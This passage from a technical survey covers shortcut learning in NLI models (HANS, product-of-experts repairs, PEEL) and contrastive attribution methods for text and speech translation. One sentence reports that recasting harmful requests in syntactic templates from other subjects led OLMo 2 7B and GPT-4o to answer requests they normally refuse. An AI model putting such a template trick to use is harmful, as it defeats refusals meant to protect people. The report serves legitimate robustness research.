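The training loss does not distinguish these models either. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve, and that BERT is not biased toward any one of them. The starting weights and the order of the training pairs then determine which one a run reaches. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* later examined the same 100 models. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation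 Dissimilarity* (2023), it found that models that follow the overlap heuristic are in different basins from models that don't, where a basin is a region of low loss separated from others by higher loss. Grouping the models by basin gives essentially the same two groups as grouping them by their scores on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

One of the 100 runs reached 66% on subject-object swaps, so BERT can learn the difference from MNLI, though it is unlikely to. This changes how to read the original HANS study, where BERT scored zero on these swaps after training on the same data, which had suggested a gap in MNLI.

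Some failures occurred in all 100 training runs. No model scored above 4% on non-entailed passives, such as the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". Every model also failed on an MNLI pair in which a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. Even the best model was barely above chance on the non-entailed overlap pairs as a whole. Every model therefore over-predicted entailment, but to such different degrees that an explanation of one copy's answer may not apply to another copy trained the same way.

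### Training against a biased model

The original HANS study improved BERT's scores by adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data. A product of experts leaves the data as they are and changes how much the model learns from each pair. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer used this approach against known dataset biases in 2019.

The first step is to train a small biased model that sees only the suspected shortcut, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise. Because it never sees the sentences, it can learn nothing except how the shortcut relates to the labels. Next comes the main model, which sees the full sentences. For each training pair, the method multiplies the main model's probability *p*ᵢ for each label by the biased model's probability *b*ᵢ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

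*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ *b*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ *b*ⱼ

The loss depends on the combined probabilities *q*, but in the simplest version training adjusts only the main model. For each pair, training pushes the main model's logit for label *i* up or down in proportion to *y*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. After training, the main model makes predictions without the biased model.

In an invented example with two labels, 100 training pairs have complete word overlap, 90 entailed and 10 not. The main model initially gives each label a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training, each entailed pair pushes the entailment logit up by 0.5 and each non-entailed pair pushes it down by 0.5. The totals are 45 up and 5 down, so the model soon learns to predict entailment from overlap.

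Suppose training now includes a biased model that has learned to give entailment a probability of 0.9 whenever the overlap is complete. The combined probability of entailment is also 0.9, since the main model does not yet favour either label. Each entailed pair pushes the logit up by only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while each non-entailed pair pushes it down by 0.9. The 90 entailed pairs therefore push it up by a total of 9, and the 10 non-entailed pairs push it down by the same amount. Overlap alone no longer moves the main model, which can reduce the loss only by finding what distinguishes the two groups, such as word order.

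Suppose the main model later gives the correct label, non-entailment, a probability of 0.8 on a subject-object swap. The products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for non-entailment and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for entailment. After rescaling, the correct label has a probability of only 0.31, so training on the pair still pushes the main model strongly towards non-entailment.

Because overlap is real evidence, a main model trained to rely on the biased model for it may do slightly worse on ordinary pairs when used alone. The method also requires someone to choose which features the biased model receives.

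### Finding the shortcuts automatically

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used GPT-4o to propose the features. They gave it batches of MNLI pairs without labels and asked for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. After they removed duplicates, faulty code and patterns with no reliable link to a label, 10 of the 625 candidates remained. Three concern word overlap, six concern negation or absolute words such as "always", and one concerns hypotheses much longer than their premises.

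A model may not use a pattern even if the pattern is linked to a label in the data. To test this, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and had a second language model check that the label still held. They then measured how much the rewriting lowered the classifier's probability for the label linked to the pattern. By this measure, BERT relied on nine patterns, and RoBERTa, which has the same basic design but more pretraining, relied on six.

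The pattern that failed the test on both models had the strongest link to its label in the data. It pairs a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. The failure is weak evidence that the models don't use the pattern, because only 27 distinct pairs had usable rewrites. The test also tends to overstate the effect of a single pattern, since the rewrites usually removed several at once.

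The three overlap patterns are much looser than the heuristic that HANS tests. One requires only that the number of shared words be more than half the length of the shorter sentence, which is true of 39% of entailed pairs. BERT and RoBERTa both relied on all three patterns, which supports the idea that partial overlap also makes models more likely to predict entailment. But BERT comes much closer to treating overlap as sufficient evidence of entailment, since it got 9.5% of the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS right, while RoBERTa got 80.5%.

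Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns as the input to the biased model in a product of experts. The table gives accuracy on HANS in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and training | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 |
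| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 78.0 |

BERT's accuracy on matched MNLI pairs fell only from 84.6% to 83.7%. Its accuracy on the entailed half of HANS also seems to have fallen slightly. Ravuru and Srivastava report a figure above 97%, but since the six parts of HANS are equal in size, an overall score of 63.8% implies about 95%. That loss is small compared with the 45-point gain on non-entailed overlap pairs.

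The size of that gain is uncertain because the three runs scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%, which gives their average a standard error of about 11 points. The gain would also be smaller, 26 points rather than 45, if measured from the 28% that the 100 ordinary BERT models averaged on the same pairs, though the training settings may have differed. The best of those 100 models reached 55%, about the same as the average repaired model.

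It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the quality of the patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the product of experts with three simpler ways of choosing features, one of which took the ten single words most strongly linked to a label. Each was run once and reached about 40% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, more than the worst of the three UNMASK runs.

Another repair, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the final layer, using a sample in which each pattern appears equally often with every label. On BERT, it reduced the average effect of removing the patterns by 62%, compared with 52% for the product of experts. It brought no improvement on HANS, possibly because most of the patterns concern negation rather than overlap, which is what HANS tests.

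### When one shortcut was hiding another

A repair can also make a model worse on some inputs. In 2023, Li and colleagues described image classifiers in which suppressing one shortcut seemed to strengthen reliance on another, and called this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a different account, using a simplified linear classifier. Each input contains a valid clue to the label and several shortcuts, and each of these has a strength *s*. The classifier is right if

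*s*(valid clue) + Σ *s*(shortcuts that agree with the label) − Σ *s*(shortcuts that disagree) > 0

where the sums leave out any shortcut that training has taught the classifier to ignore.

Suppose that the valid clue has strength 1, shortcut A has 1.5 and shortcut B has 1. On inputs where only A is misleading, the total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. If a repair removes B, the total falls to −0.5 and the classifier is wrong. It relies on A no more than before, but it has lost B, which happened to offset A here. On inputs where both shortcuts mislead, the repair raises the total from −1.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, no repair lowers accuracy on the worst group of inputs, even when it lowers accuracy on other groups.

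Reducing reliance on one shortcut also worsened another in a neural network trained to tell land birds from water birds. Alavi placed the birds on backgrounds that usually matched their type and added a watermark that was also linked to the label. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds reduced accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark instead reduced accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with swapped backgrounds and to 85.8% with randomised watermarks. Randomising both raised it to 98.2%.

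Alavi demonstrates the effect only in simulations and images, but it could also arise in NLI. In the MNLI pair "I don't care" and "I care", the word overlap favours entailment, while the lack of negation in the second sentence favours contradiction. A model that uses both shortcuts may get this pair right. If a repair removed only the negation shortcut, nothing would offset the overlap shortcut, and the model might start to answer "entailment".

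For NLI, Alavi trained models on MNLI pairs rewritten in ways meant to preserve the label, then tested them on HANS. The overall score rose from 59.0% with ordinary training to 62.4% with rewrites selected by Alavi's procedure, PEEL. Using all 12 kinds of rewrite without selection did better, at 64.7%. A variant that derives candidate shortcuts from the model's own mistakes found only stylistic features and scored 62.8%. These gains are modest, and always answering "entailment" scores 50% on HANS.

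Rewriting examples can teach the model something false if an edit changes the correct answer but keeps the old label. In the bird experiment, Alavi deliberately swapped in the wrong kind of bird in 5% of the edited images. When training randomised only the backgrounds, this reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In NLI, changing one word can change the label. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their accepted rewrites by hand and found that six no longer matched the original label, though they used the rewrites to test models rather than to train them.

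### Larger models after fine-tuning

RoBERTa's scores show that better pretraining can weaken the heuristics without any repair. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two much larger models, with 8 billion and 7 billion weights, on a small part of MNLI. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI, matched | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
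|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |

Both models did far better than BERT on non-entailed pairs, but almost all their errors were still wrong answers of "entailment". Llama gave that answer to about 60% of the non-entailed pairs and almost never rejected an entailed one. RoBERTa, which is far smaller, scored 50.5% on average across the three non-entailed parts in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Gao and colleagues trained Llama on less data and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Llama's results still show that billions of weights and a high MNLI score are not enough to prevent the problem.

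Gao and colleagues also tried to repair the models by describing the right and wrong approaches in words. Their training objective is

*L* = *L*₀ + λ(*L*₊ − γ*L*₋)

Here *L*₀ is the ordinary loss, *L*₊ is the loss when a statement of the right principle precedes the training example, and *L*₋ is the loss when a misleading rule precedes it. λ and γ are the weights on the added terms. Because *L*₋ is subtracted, training makes the correct label less likely after the misleading rule. The aim is for the model to connect correct answers with the right principle.

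Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen. Putting the right principle before each training example raised Llama's accuracy to 42.3% but lowered Qwen's to 43.4%. A written warning about a shortcut therefore helped only a little, even when it was included in the training.

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) examined another way large models might acquire the heuristic. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and such text might exaggerate the patterns in the human data. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to write MNLI-style pairs. They trained a second copy on a share of the MNLI training pairs, ranging from none to nearly all, and then on the pairs the first copy wrote.

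Complete overlap occurred in 3.9% of the synthetic entailed pairs, compared with 1.6% of the entailed pairs in MNLI. But it was also more common in the other two synthetic classes, so it predicted entailment only slightly better than in MNLI. About 92% of the synthetic pairs with complete overlap were entailed, compared with 90% of such MNLI pairs. Accordingly, adding synthetic data did not consistently lower HANS scores, although adding more MNLI data usually helped more or did less harm.

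Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased synthetic set in which every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Training on this set pushed accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs towards zero. A pretrained model with 7 billion weights will therefore learn the heuristic if it predicts the labels in the fine-tuning data well enough.

### Models that answer from a prompt

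The models discussed so far were fine-tuned on MNLI, so they could have learned the heuristic from its labels. Many current systems instead receive an instruction and a pair of sentences, and answer without further training. If such a model follows the overlap heuristic, it must have learned it in earlier training or from examples in the prompt. Adding counterexamples to MNLI would not change that model, and its HANS score would not show what fine-tuning on MNLI teaches.

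*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) compared fine-tuned BERT models with GPT-4o, which received only an instruction and the sentence pair. The BERT models scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, averaged over ten runs, and answered "entailment" to 94.7% of HANS pairs. GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. The paper also cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues in which ChatGPT-3.5 scored 75% on HANS.

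GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 82% means that it got at least 64% of the non-entailed pairs right, even if it made no mistakes on the entailed ones. So it did not simply follow the heuristic, and it did much better on the non-entailed pairs than the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models did on average. But HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4o may have seen it in training.

Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o an Abstract Meaning Representation of each sentence, a diagram-like description of who did what to whom. This raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score from 91% to 75%. They found that the descriptions exaggerated small differences in wording, so GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often, including when the two sentences meant the same thing. Because most models err towards entailment on HANS, a general lean towards "non-entailment" can raise the score without better reasoning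 about sentence structure.

These results come from a single prompt template and a model released in 2024. They are a poor guide to newer systems that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, since that reasoning could include checking who did what to whom.

### Sentence templates tied to subjects

A prompted model can also have syntactic shortcuts unrelated to word overlap. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about countries nearly always follow one template in the training data, a model may learn to treat the template as a sign that the answer is a country. In their main example, a model correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with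 a similar grammatical form.

To test this under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements that linked pairs of names. Each kind of relation, such as a place and its country or a book and its genre, had its own template. The templates used neutral wording, like "X is related to Y", so that only the form of the sentence indicated the subject. The researchers then tested the models on the same pairs with altered wording, and with templates from other subjects. The table gives the share of correct answers from the instruction-tuned versions.

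| Model size | Template | Original wording | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Own subject | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1 billion | Other subject | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7 billion | Own subject | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7 billion | Other subject | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13 billion | Own subject | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13 billion | Other subject | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

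Replacing key words with their opposites reversed the meaning but made almost no difference within a subject. Switching to another subject's template cut accuracy by about half, although the names and their relation stayed the same. Simple memory of which names go together cannot explain this drop, because a model relying on it would have ignored the template. The drop was no smaller in the largest model than in the smallest.

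The random-word results complicate the claim that the shortcut is syntactic. These prompts keep the same sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on the sequence alone should have done well on them, but accuracy was at most 0.24 within a subject. The antonym prompts keep most of the original words, so the models may have relied on those words as well as on the grammatical form. Shaib and colleagues concede that completely separating syntax from meaning is hard.

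They also tested models without fine-tuning them, using tasks from FlanV2, a large dataset for training models to follow instructions. On a sentiment task, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the template came from another subject. On an NLI task based on SNLI, it fell from 0.61 to 0.46.

Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, hardly changed on the NLI task, scoring 0.84 on the task's own templates and 0.81 on others. On the sentiment task, its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.22 with antonyms but rose from 0.50 to 0.67 with paraphrases. All its sentiment scores are close to multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that there were few test prompts and these changes could be due to chance. Shaib and colleagues also report signs of the shortcut in GPT-4o. The evidence is strongest for OLMo 2, where they controlled the training data.

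Such a shortcut can matter outside grammar tests. Shaib and colleagues found that phrasing harmful requests in templates tied to other subjects could get OLMo 2 7B and a version of GPT-4o to answer requests they would normally refuse.

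## Scoring input words by the gap between two outputs

Two copies of a model can reach the same answer by different rules, so an explanation has to come from the copy that gave the answer. The most direct approach scores each input word by how much it adds to the gap between the target and the foil. Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods to do this, namely gradient norm, gradient times input, and erasure. In their grammar tests and user study, the contrastive versions mostly did better than the non-contrastive ones. The mathematics shows why adding a foil can help and which weaknesses of the original methods remain.

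### Which number to explain

The number to explain could be the target's logit, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. For a target *t*, the softmax function gives

log *p*(*t*) = *z*(*t*) − log Σⱼ exp *z*(*j*)

The last term normalises the probabilities and involves every possible output *j*. It has the same value for the target and the foil *f*, so it cancels in the difference:

log *p*(*t*) − log *p*(*f*) = *z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*)

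An explanation of the gap between two logits also explains the gap between the corresponding log-probabilities, because the softmax normalizer cancels and the two gaps are equal. The normalizer doesn't cancel in the gap between two plain probabilities, so that gap also depends on all the other outputs.

A single logit is a poor target for explanation because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows this with a linear model, in which each input feature adds its value times a weight to each logit. Raising one feature's weight by the same amount for every output shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. This changes the feature's score when a single logit is explained, but not when the difference between two logits is explained.

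### Three scores and their contrastive forms

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Suppose for now that each word is one token, and let *x*ᵢ be the embedding of word *i*. The gradient of an output with respect to *x*ᵢ, written ∇ᵢ, is a list of the same length, where each number is the rate at which the output changes as the matching number in the embedding increases slightly. The table gives the three scores with logits as the outputs.

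| Method | Plain score of word *i* | Contrastive score of word *i* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇ᵢ *z*(*t*)‖₁ | ‖∇ᵢ [*z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*)]‖₁ |
| Gradient times input | ∇ᵢ *z*(*t*) · *x*ᵢ | ∇ᵢ [*z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*)] · *x*ᵢ |
| Erasure | *z*(*t*) − *z*₋ᵢ(*t*) | [*z*(*t*) − *z*₋ᵢ(*t*)] − [*z*(*f*) − *z*₋ᵢ(*f*)] |

The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the numbers in the gradient. It measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the word's embedding. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output kept changing at its present rate. Erasure measures this fall directly by running the model again with zeros in place of the embedding, which gives the logits *z*₋ᵢ.

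For gradient times input and erasure, the contrastive score is the word's plain score for the target minus its plain score for the foil. This doesn't work for the gradient norm. For example, if the gradient with respect to a word's embedding is (2, −1) for the target's logit and (2, 1) for the foil's logit, both gradients have an L1 norm of 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0. But the gradient of the logit difference is (0, −2), which has an L1 norm of 2.

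The contrastive norm therefore measures how sensitive the choice is to this word, but not which output the word favours. It would still be 2 if the target and the foil were swapped. Gradient times input gives the word 1.5 for the target and 2.5 for the foil, so its contrastive score is −1 and the word favours the foil. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their user study partly because it doesn't indicate direction.

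### "Barking" rather than "crying"

Consider again GPT-2's prediction of "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Erased word | Fall in the logit of "barking" | Fall in the logit of "crying" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| dog | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Plain erasure ranks "from" above "dog", but with "crying" as the foil, "dog" comes first.

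The score of 1.8 means that erasing "dog" divides the ratio of the probability of "barking" to that of "crying" by exp(1.8), or about 6. If "barking" was 12 times as probable as "crying" before the erasure, it would be about twice as probable after.

The zero for "from" means only that it doesn't affect this choice. The scores also may not add up to the gap between the logits, because the effect of erasing two words together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

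### How a plain explanation mixes the foils

Explaining the target's log-probability may seem to avoid the need for a foil, but it actually brings in all of them. The normalising term is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and its gradient is the average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the probabilities of the outputs. This gives

∇ log *p*(*t*) = ∇*z*(*t*) − Σⱼ *p*(*j*) ∇*z*(*j*)

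*Generalized Data Weighting via Class-level Gradient Manipulation* (2021) derives the same step for the training loss, −log *p*(*t*).

Since the probabilities add up to 1, ∇*z*(*t*) equals Σⱼ *p*(*j*) ∇*z*(*t*). Both terms then fit into one sum:

∇ log *p*(*t*) = Σⱼ *p*(*j*) ∇[*z*(*t*) − *z*(*j*)]

Each bracket is the gap between the target and one output. A plain gradient explanation of a log-probability is therefore an average of the contrastive explanations for every foil, weighted by each foil's probability. The target also appears in the sum but contributes zero.

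With two labels, only one contrast remains:

∇ log *p*(*t*) = *p*(*f*) ∇[*z*(*t*) − *z*(*f*)]

For a film review classifier with two labels, naming the foil multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking, so a contrastive explanation adds nothing to a plain explanation of the log-probability.

Even with only three labels, a plain explanation is a mixture of contrasts. Suppose an NLI model gives entailment a probability of 0.85, neutral 0.11 and contradiction 0.04. The plain explanation of "entailment" is then 0.11 times the contrast with "neutral" plus 0.04 times the contrast with "contradiction", so a word that only helps to rule out contradiction gets little credit. Similarly, if a language model gives "crying" a probability of 0.001, the reasons for preferring "barking" to "crying" have a weight of 0.001 in the plain explanation of "barking".

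Wang and Wang propose using a version of this mixture as an explanation, with the foils' weights rescaled to add up to 1. They prove that for gradient methods it gives the same scores as explaining the target's probability, apart from the overall scale. An explanation of a probability is therefore contrastive, unlike an explanation of a logit. Wang and Wang point out that researchers and popular software often fail to distinguish between explaining probabilities and explaining logits.

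Their example is a photograph that a classifier labels a northern fulmar with probability 0.731 and a black-footed albatross with probability 0.221. They used GradCAM, a gradient method that scores regions of an image, to find the regions that counted against "albatross", and blurred them. This should have raised the probability of "albatross", but lowered it to 0.013. Blurring the regions chosen with the weighted contrast instead raised it to 0.835.

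Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, confirmed the pattern on many bird photographs. When they kept only the regions that favoured the second most probable species and blurred the rest, that species' average share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with plain GradCAM and to 0.759 with the weighted version. In another experiment on nine image classifiers, they changed the pixels in the direction of the gradient scores. Plain scores mainly raised the target's logit, while contrastive scores raised its probability, whether the foil was the weighted mixture or only the strongest rival.

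The average holds exactly only for gradients, which describe small changes. Erasing a word can be a large change, and its effect on the log-probability is

log *p*(*t*) − log *p*₋ᵢ(*t*) = log Σⱼ *p*(*j*) exp *S*(*j*)

where *S*(*j*) is the word's contrastive erasure score with *j* as the foil. Because of the exponential, an improbable foil can dominate if its score is large.

Suppose "barking" and the other verbs in "-ing" have a combined probability of 0.99, and "from" scores 0 for each of them. All other words, such as "bark", share the remaining 0.01, and "from" scores 6 for each. If gradient times input produced these contrastive scores, its score for "from" in an explanation of the log-probability would be only 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. Erasure would give log(0.99 + 0.01 × exp 6), or about 1.6. The gradient score is small because the model already gives "bark" almost no probability when "from"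 is in the input.

### How much the choice of foil matters

In the dog example, changing the foil changes which word stands out, but this may not be typical. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied errors that open language models made on standard tests, asking why a model preferred a wrong token to a correct one. For each of 12 errors, they also tried three other pairs of tokens. On average, 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

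One reason may be that plausible corrections of the same error resemble one another. Yin and Neubig computed contrastive explanations of GPT-2's predictions for thousands of foils and grouped the foils with similar explanations. When the target was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". These words differ in grammatical role, but GPT-2 seems to rule them all out using much the same evidence. A new foil should therefore change the explanation most when it differs from the target in a new respect, as "walking" and "crying" do from "barking".

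### Saturation, gaps and cost

The gradient of the target's log-probability can be close to zero even for a word that matters a lot, because the weights of all the foils in the weighted average add up to 1 − *p*(*t*). If the target has a probability of 0.999, they add up to only 0.001, so the gradient scores are small too. This doesn't change the ranking of the words in one input, but it makes scores from different inputs hard to compare. Explaining the logit difference instead avoids the factor of 1 − *p*(*t*).

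Logits can also stop responding to the input. Suppose part of a network detects that a sentence is about dogs by computing min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* is 1 if "dog" occurs and *b* is 1 if "leash" occurs. When both occur, the sum is 2, but the result is capped at 1. Small changes to *a* or *b* then have no effect, so both gradients are zero. Erasing one word has no effect either, because the other is enough to keep the result at 1. Only erasing both would show that they matter. Comparing the output with a foil does not solve this problem.

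Tan and colleagues found that gradients did worse than layer-wise relevance propagation, which replaces the ordinary gradient calculation with rules suited to each part of the network. For 60 errors, they masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong output. This took 1.7 tokens on average with the best version of relevance propagation and 3.7 with gradients, which failed altogether in two cases. If the gradient scores were norms, part of the difference may come from their having no sign, since a norm can give a high score to a word that favours the correct output, and masking that word would not help.

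Erasure doesn't depend on gradients, but replacing a word's embedding with zeros creates an input unlike anything in the training data. A logit may therefore fall because the sentence has a gap rather than because that particular word is missing. Taking the difference between the two logits cancels this effect if the gap lowers both equally. But a damaged sentence may push the model towards whichever output is more common in general, which would change the contrastive score.

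Erasure also usually takes more computation. Gradient methods can score every input word for one contrast with one run of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. Erasure needs an extra run for each word. That is manageable for a short sentence, but the inputs in one of Tan and colleagues' tests averaged 12,374 tokens.

Erasure can take less computation than the gradient methods when there are many foils, because each run with a word erased gives the logits of all outputs at once, whereas each foil's gradient needs its own backward pass. For a sentence of 20 words and 10,000 foils, erasure needs 21 runs in principle, and the gradient methods need about 10,000 backward passes. Yin and Neubig nevertheless left erasure out when they grouped foils, citing the computation it requires.

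### Words made of several tokens

The formulas so far compare two single tokens, but many words consist of several. Suppose the target consists of token *a* followed by token *b*, and the foil is the single token *c*. The gap between their log-probabilities is

*z*(*a*) − *z*(*c*) + log *p*(*b* after *a*)

The normalising terms for *a* and *c* cancel as before, but the probability of *b* comes from a later run with its own normalising term. The gap between the words is therefore no longer a difference between two logits.

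*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem in Italian translations of English speech. For a speaker who called herself "the classic Asian student", the model produced the feminine "studentessa", which consists of the tokens "studente" and "ssa". Multiplying the token probabilities gave 0.899 for "studentessa" and 0.908 for the masculine foil, "studente", so the foil appeared more probable than the model's output. The figure for "studente" was too high because it included the cases in which the model went on to add "ssa".

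They corrected this with a method by Pimentel and Meister, which also accounts for how likely the next token is to begin a new word. This lowered the probability of "studente" to 0.004. The correction reversed the order of the two words in fewer than ten examples, and it did not significantly affect how often the explanations identified sounds that could change the translation.

A single word may also be too small a unit to contrast. Tan and colleagues used the first token at which an answer went wrong as the target, and required a foil that would correct the answer. They found usable pairs for only 17% to 41% of the errors, depending on the test. In three of the four tests, the most common obstacle was the lack of a suitable foil. They suggest contrasting whole phrases or reasoning steps when an error builds up gradually.

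### Grammatical gender in translation

A translation model has two inputs, the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already written, and Yin and Neubig score the words of both. In one example, a model translates "You cannot bring your dog here" into French and chooses the formal "votre" for "your". The plain explanation marks only English words, which don't show how formal the translation should be. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the explanation also marks "Vous" and "pouvez", the formal words at the start of the translation.

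Conti and colleagues extended contrastive explanation to models that translate speech. They studied English words that refer to the speaker and need a grammatical gender in Spanish, French or Italian. The word "curious" in "I am curious" becomes "curiosa" or "curioso" in Italian. The English words don't reveal the gender, but the model may use cues from the speaker's voice.

The input is a spectrogram, a map of how strong the sound is at each frequency and moment. The method divides it into segments and runs the model 20,000 times, each time silencing a random half or so of the segments. It scores each run by how the probabilities of the target and foil changed, then averages these scores for each segment. Conti and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a run, where *p*′ is a probability after silencing:

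Difference scorer: [*p*(*t*) − *p*′(*t*)] − [*p*(*f*) − *p*′(*f*)]

Relative scorer: *p*(*t*) / [*p*(*t*) + *p*(*f*)] − *p*′(*t*) / [*p*′(*t*) + *p*′(*f*)]

The difference scorer has the same form as contrastive erasure but uses probabilities instead of logits. The substitution matters when the target is much more probable than the foil. In the following invented example, the feminine target starts at a probability of 0.90 and the masculine foil at 0.01.

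| Silenced sound | Target after | Foil after | Difference score | Relative score | Fall in log-probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the word itself | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.445 | 0 | 0 |
| A cue to gender | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 2.5 |

Silencing one sound in the word halves both outputs' probabilities, so their ratio stays the same. The difference scorer still scores this sound higher than the cue to gender, because the target's probability was much larger and halving it produced a larger drop. The relative scorer gives the sound zero and picks out the cue to gender.

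The last column points to subtracting plain probabilities as the source of the problem. The target's share of the two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logarithms, so the relative scorer measures a change in that gap on a different scale. Contrastive erasure therefore avoids the problem if it subtracts logits or log-probabilities instead.

For translation into French, the difference scorer's maps had a correlation of 0.93 with non-contrastive maps, compared with 0.33 for the relative scorer's. Conti and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring parts of each spectrogram. After they deleted 2% using the difference scorer, the model produced either form of the word in fewer than 20% of cases. With the relative scorer, it still did so in over 30% of cases after they deleted 20%. Beyond that point, the input was too damaged for the output to mean much, so the problem of unnatural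 inputs affects sound as well as text.

Deleting the top 5% of features under the relative scorer turned more than 70% of the remaining feminine words masculine. The rate at which masculine words turned feminine levelled off at about 30%. These figures exclude the many cases in which the model produced neither form. If the model produces masculine forms by default, general damage to the input could also turn feminine words masculine. Comparing these results with random deletions of the same size would help separate that effect from the loss of a real cue.

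*Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, a follow-up by Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), used the relative scorer to find which sounds carry the cue. Deleting up to 20% of the spectrogram changed the gender in 37% to 47% of examples, depending on the language and model, and the researchers concentrated on these examples. The highest scores lay between 350 and 2,500 Hz, although the researchers had expected the model to rely on pitch. This is the range of the formants, resonances that help distinguish vowels and also differ between male and female voices. The model may still use pitch, since nearly every deletion that changed the gender included some of the pitch range.

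The word with the highest score was often "I". In the more accurate of the two types of model, it came first in 36% to 46% of the examples in which the gender changed, compared with 25% to 33% of all examples. "I" has no gender, but the model seems to use it to find the speaker's voice and then connect that voice to the word that needs a gender. The result is more striking because "I" is short, and each word's score was the highest score at any point within it, which gives longer words more chances to come first.

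A model that uses this rule can be right about most speakers and still fail for those whose voices don't fit the rule. Conti and colleagues give transgender people and people with vocal impairments as examples.

The follow-up also supports the idea of a masculine default. In the more accurate model, deletions changed 52% to 67% of feminine choices but only 19% to 25% of masculine ones. The researchers then replaced the model's internal representation of the sound with zeros, so that it had to choose a form using only the translation so far. On average, the masculine form received 74% to 81% of the two forms' combined probability. It was also more probable, on average, for words that the model had made feminine when it could use the sound. A saliency map cannot show such a default, because the preference comes from the model's weights rather than from any part of the input.

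## Isolating the internal direction that separates two labels

Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so scores for single input words measure its effect poorly. Erasing "judge" from a hypothesis changes the overlap, but also whom the sentence is about. Jacovi and colleagues instead work on the hidden vector *h*, the list of numbers that the encoder passes to the final layer. They identify the part of *h* that determines whether the model predicts the target or the foil, then remove information about overlap from *h* and measure how much the prediction changes.

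### One direction for each pair of labels

If *w*(*t*) is the target's row of weights in the final layer and *w*(*f*) is the foil's, the gap between the two logits is

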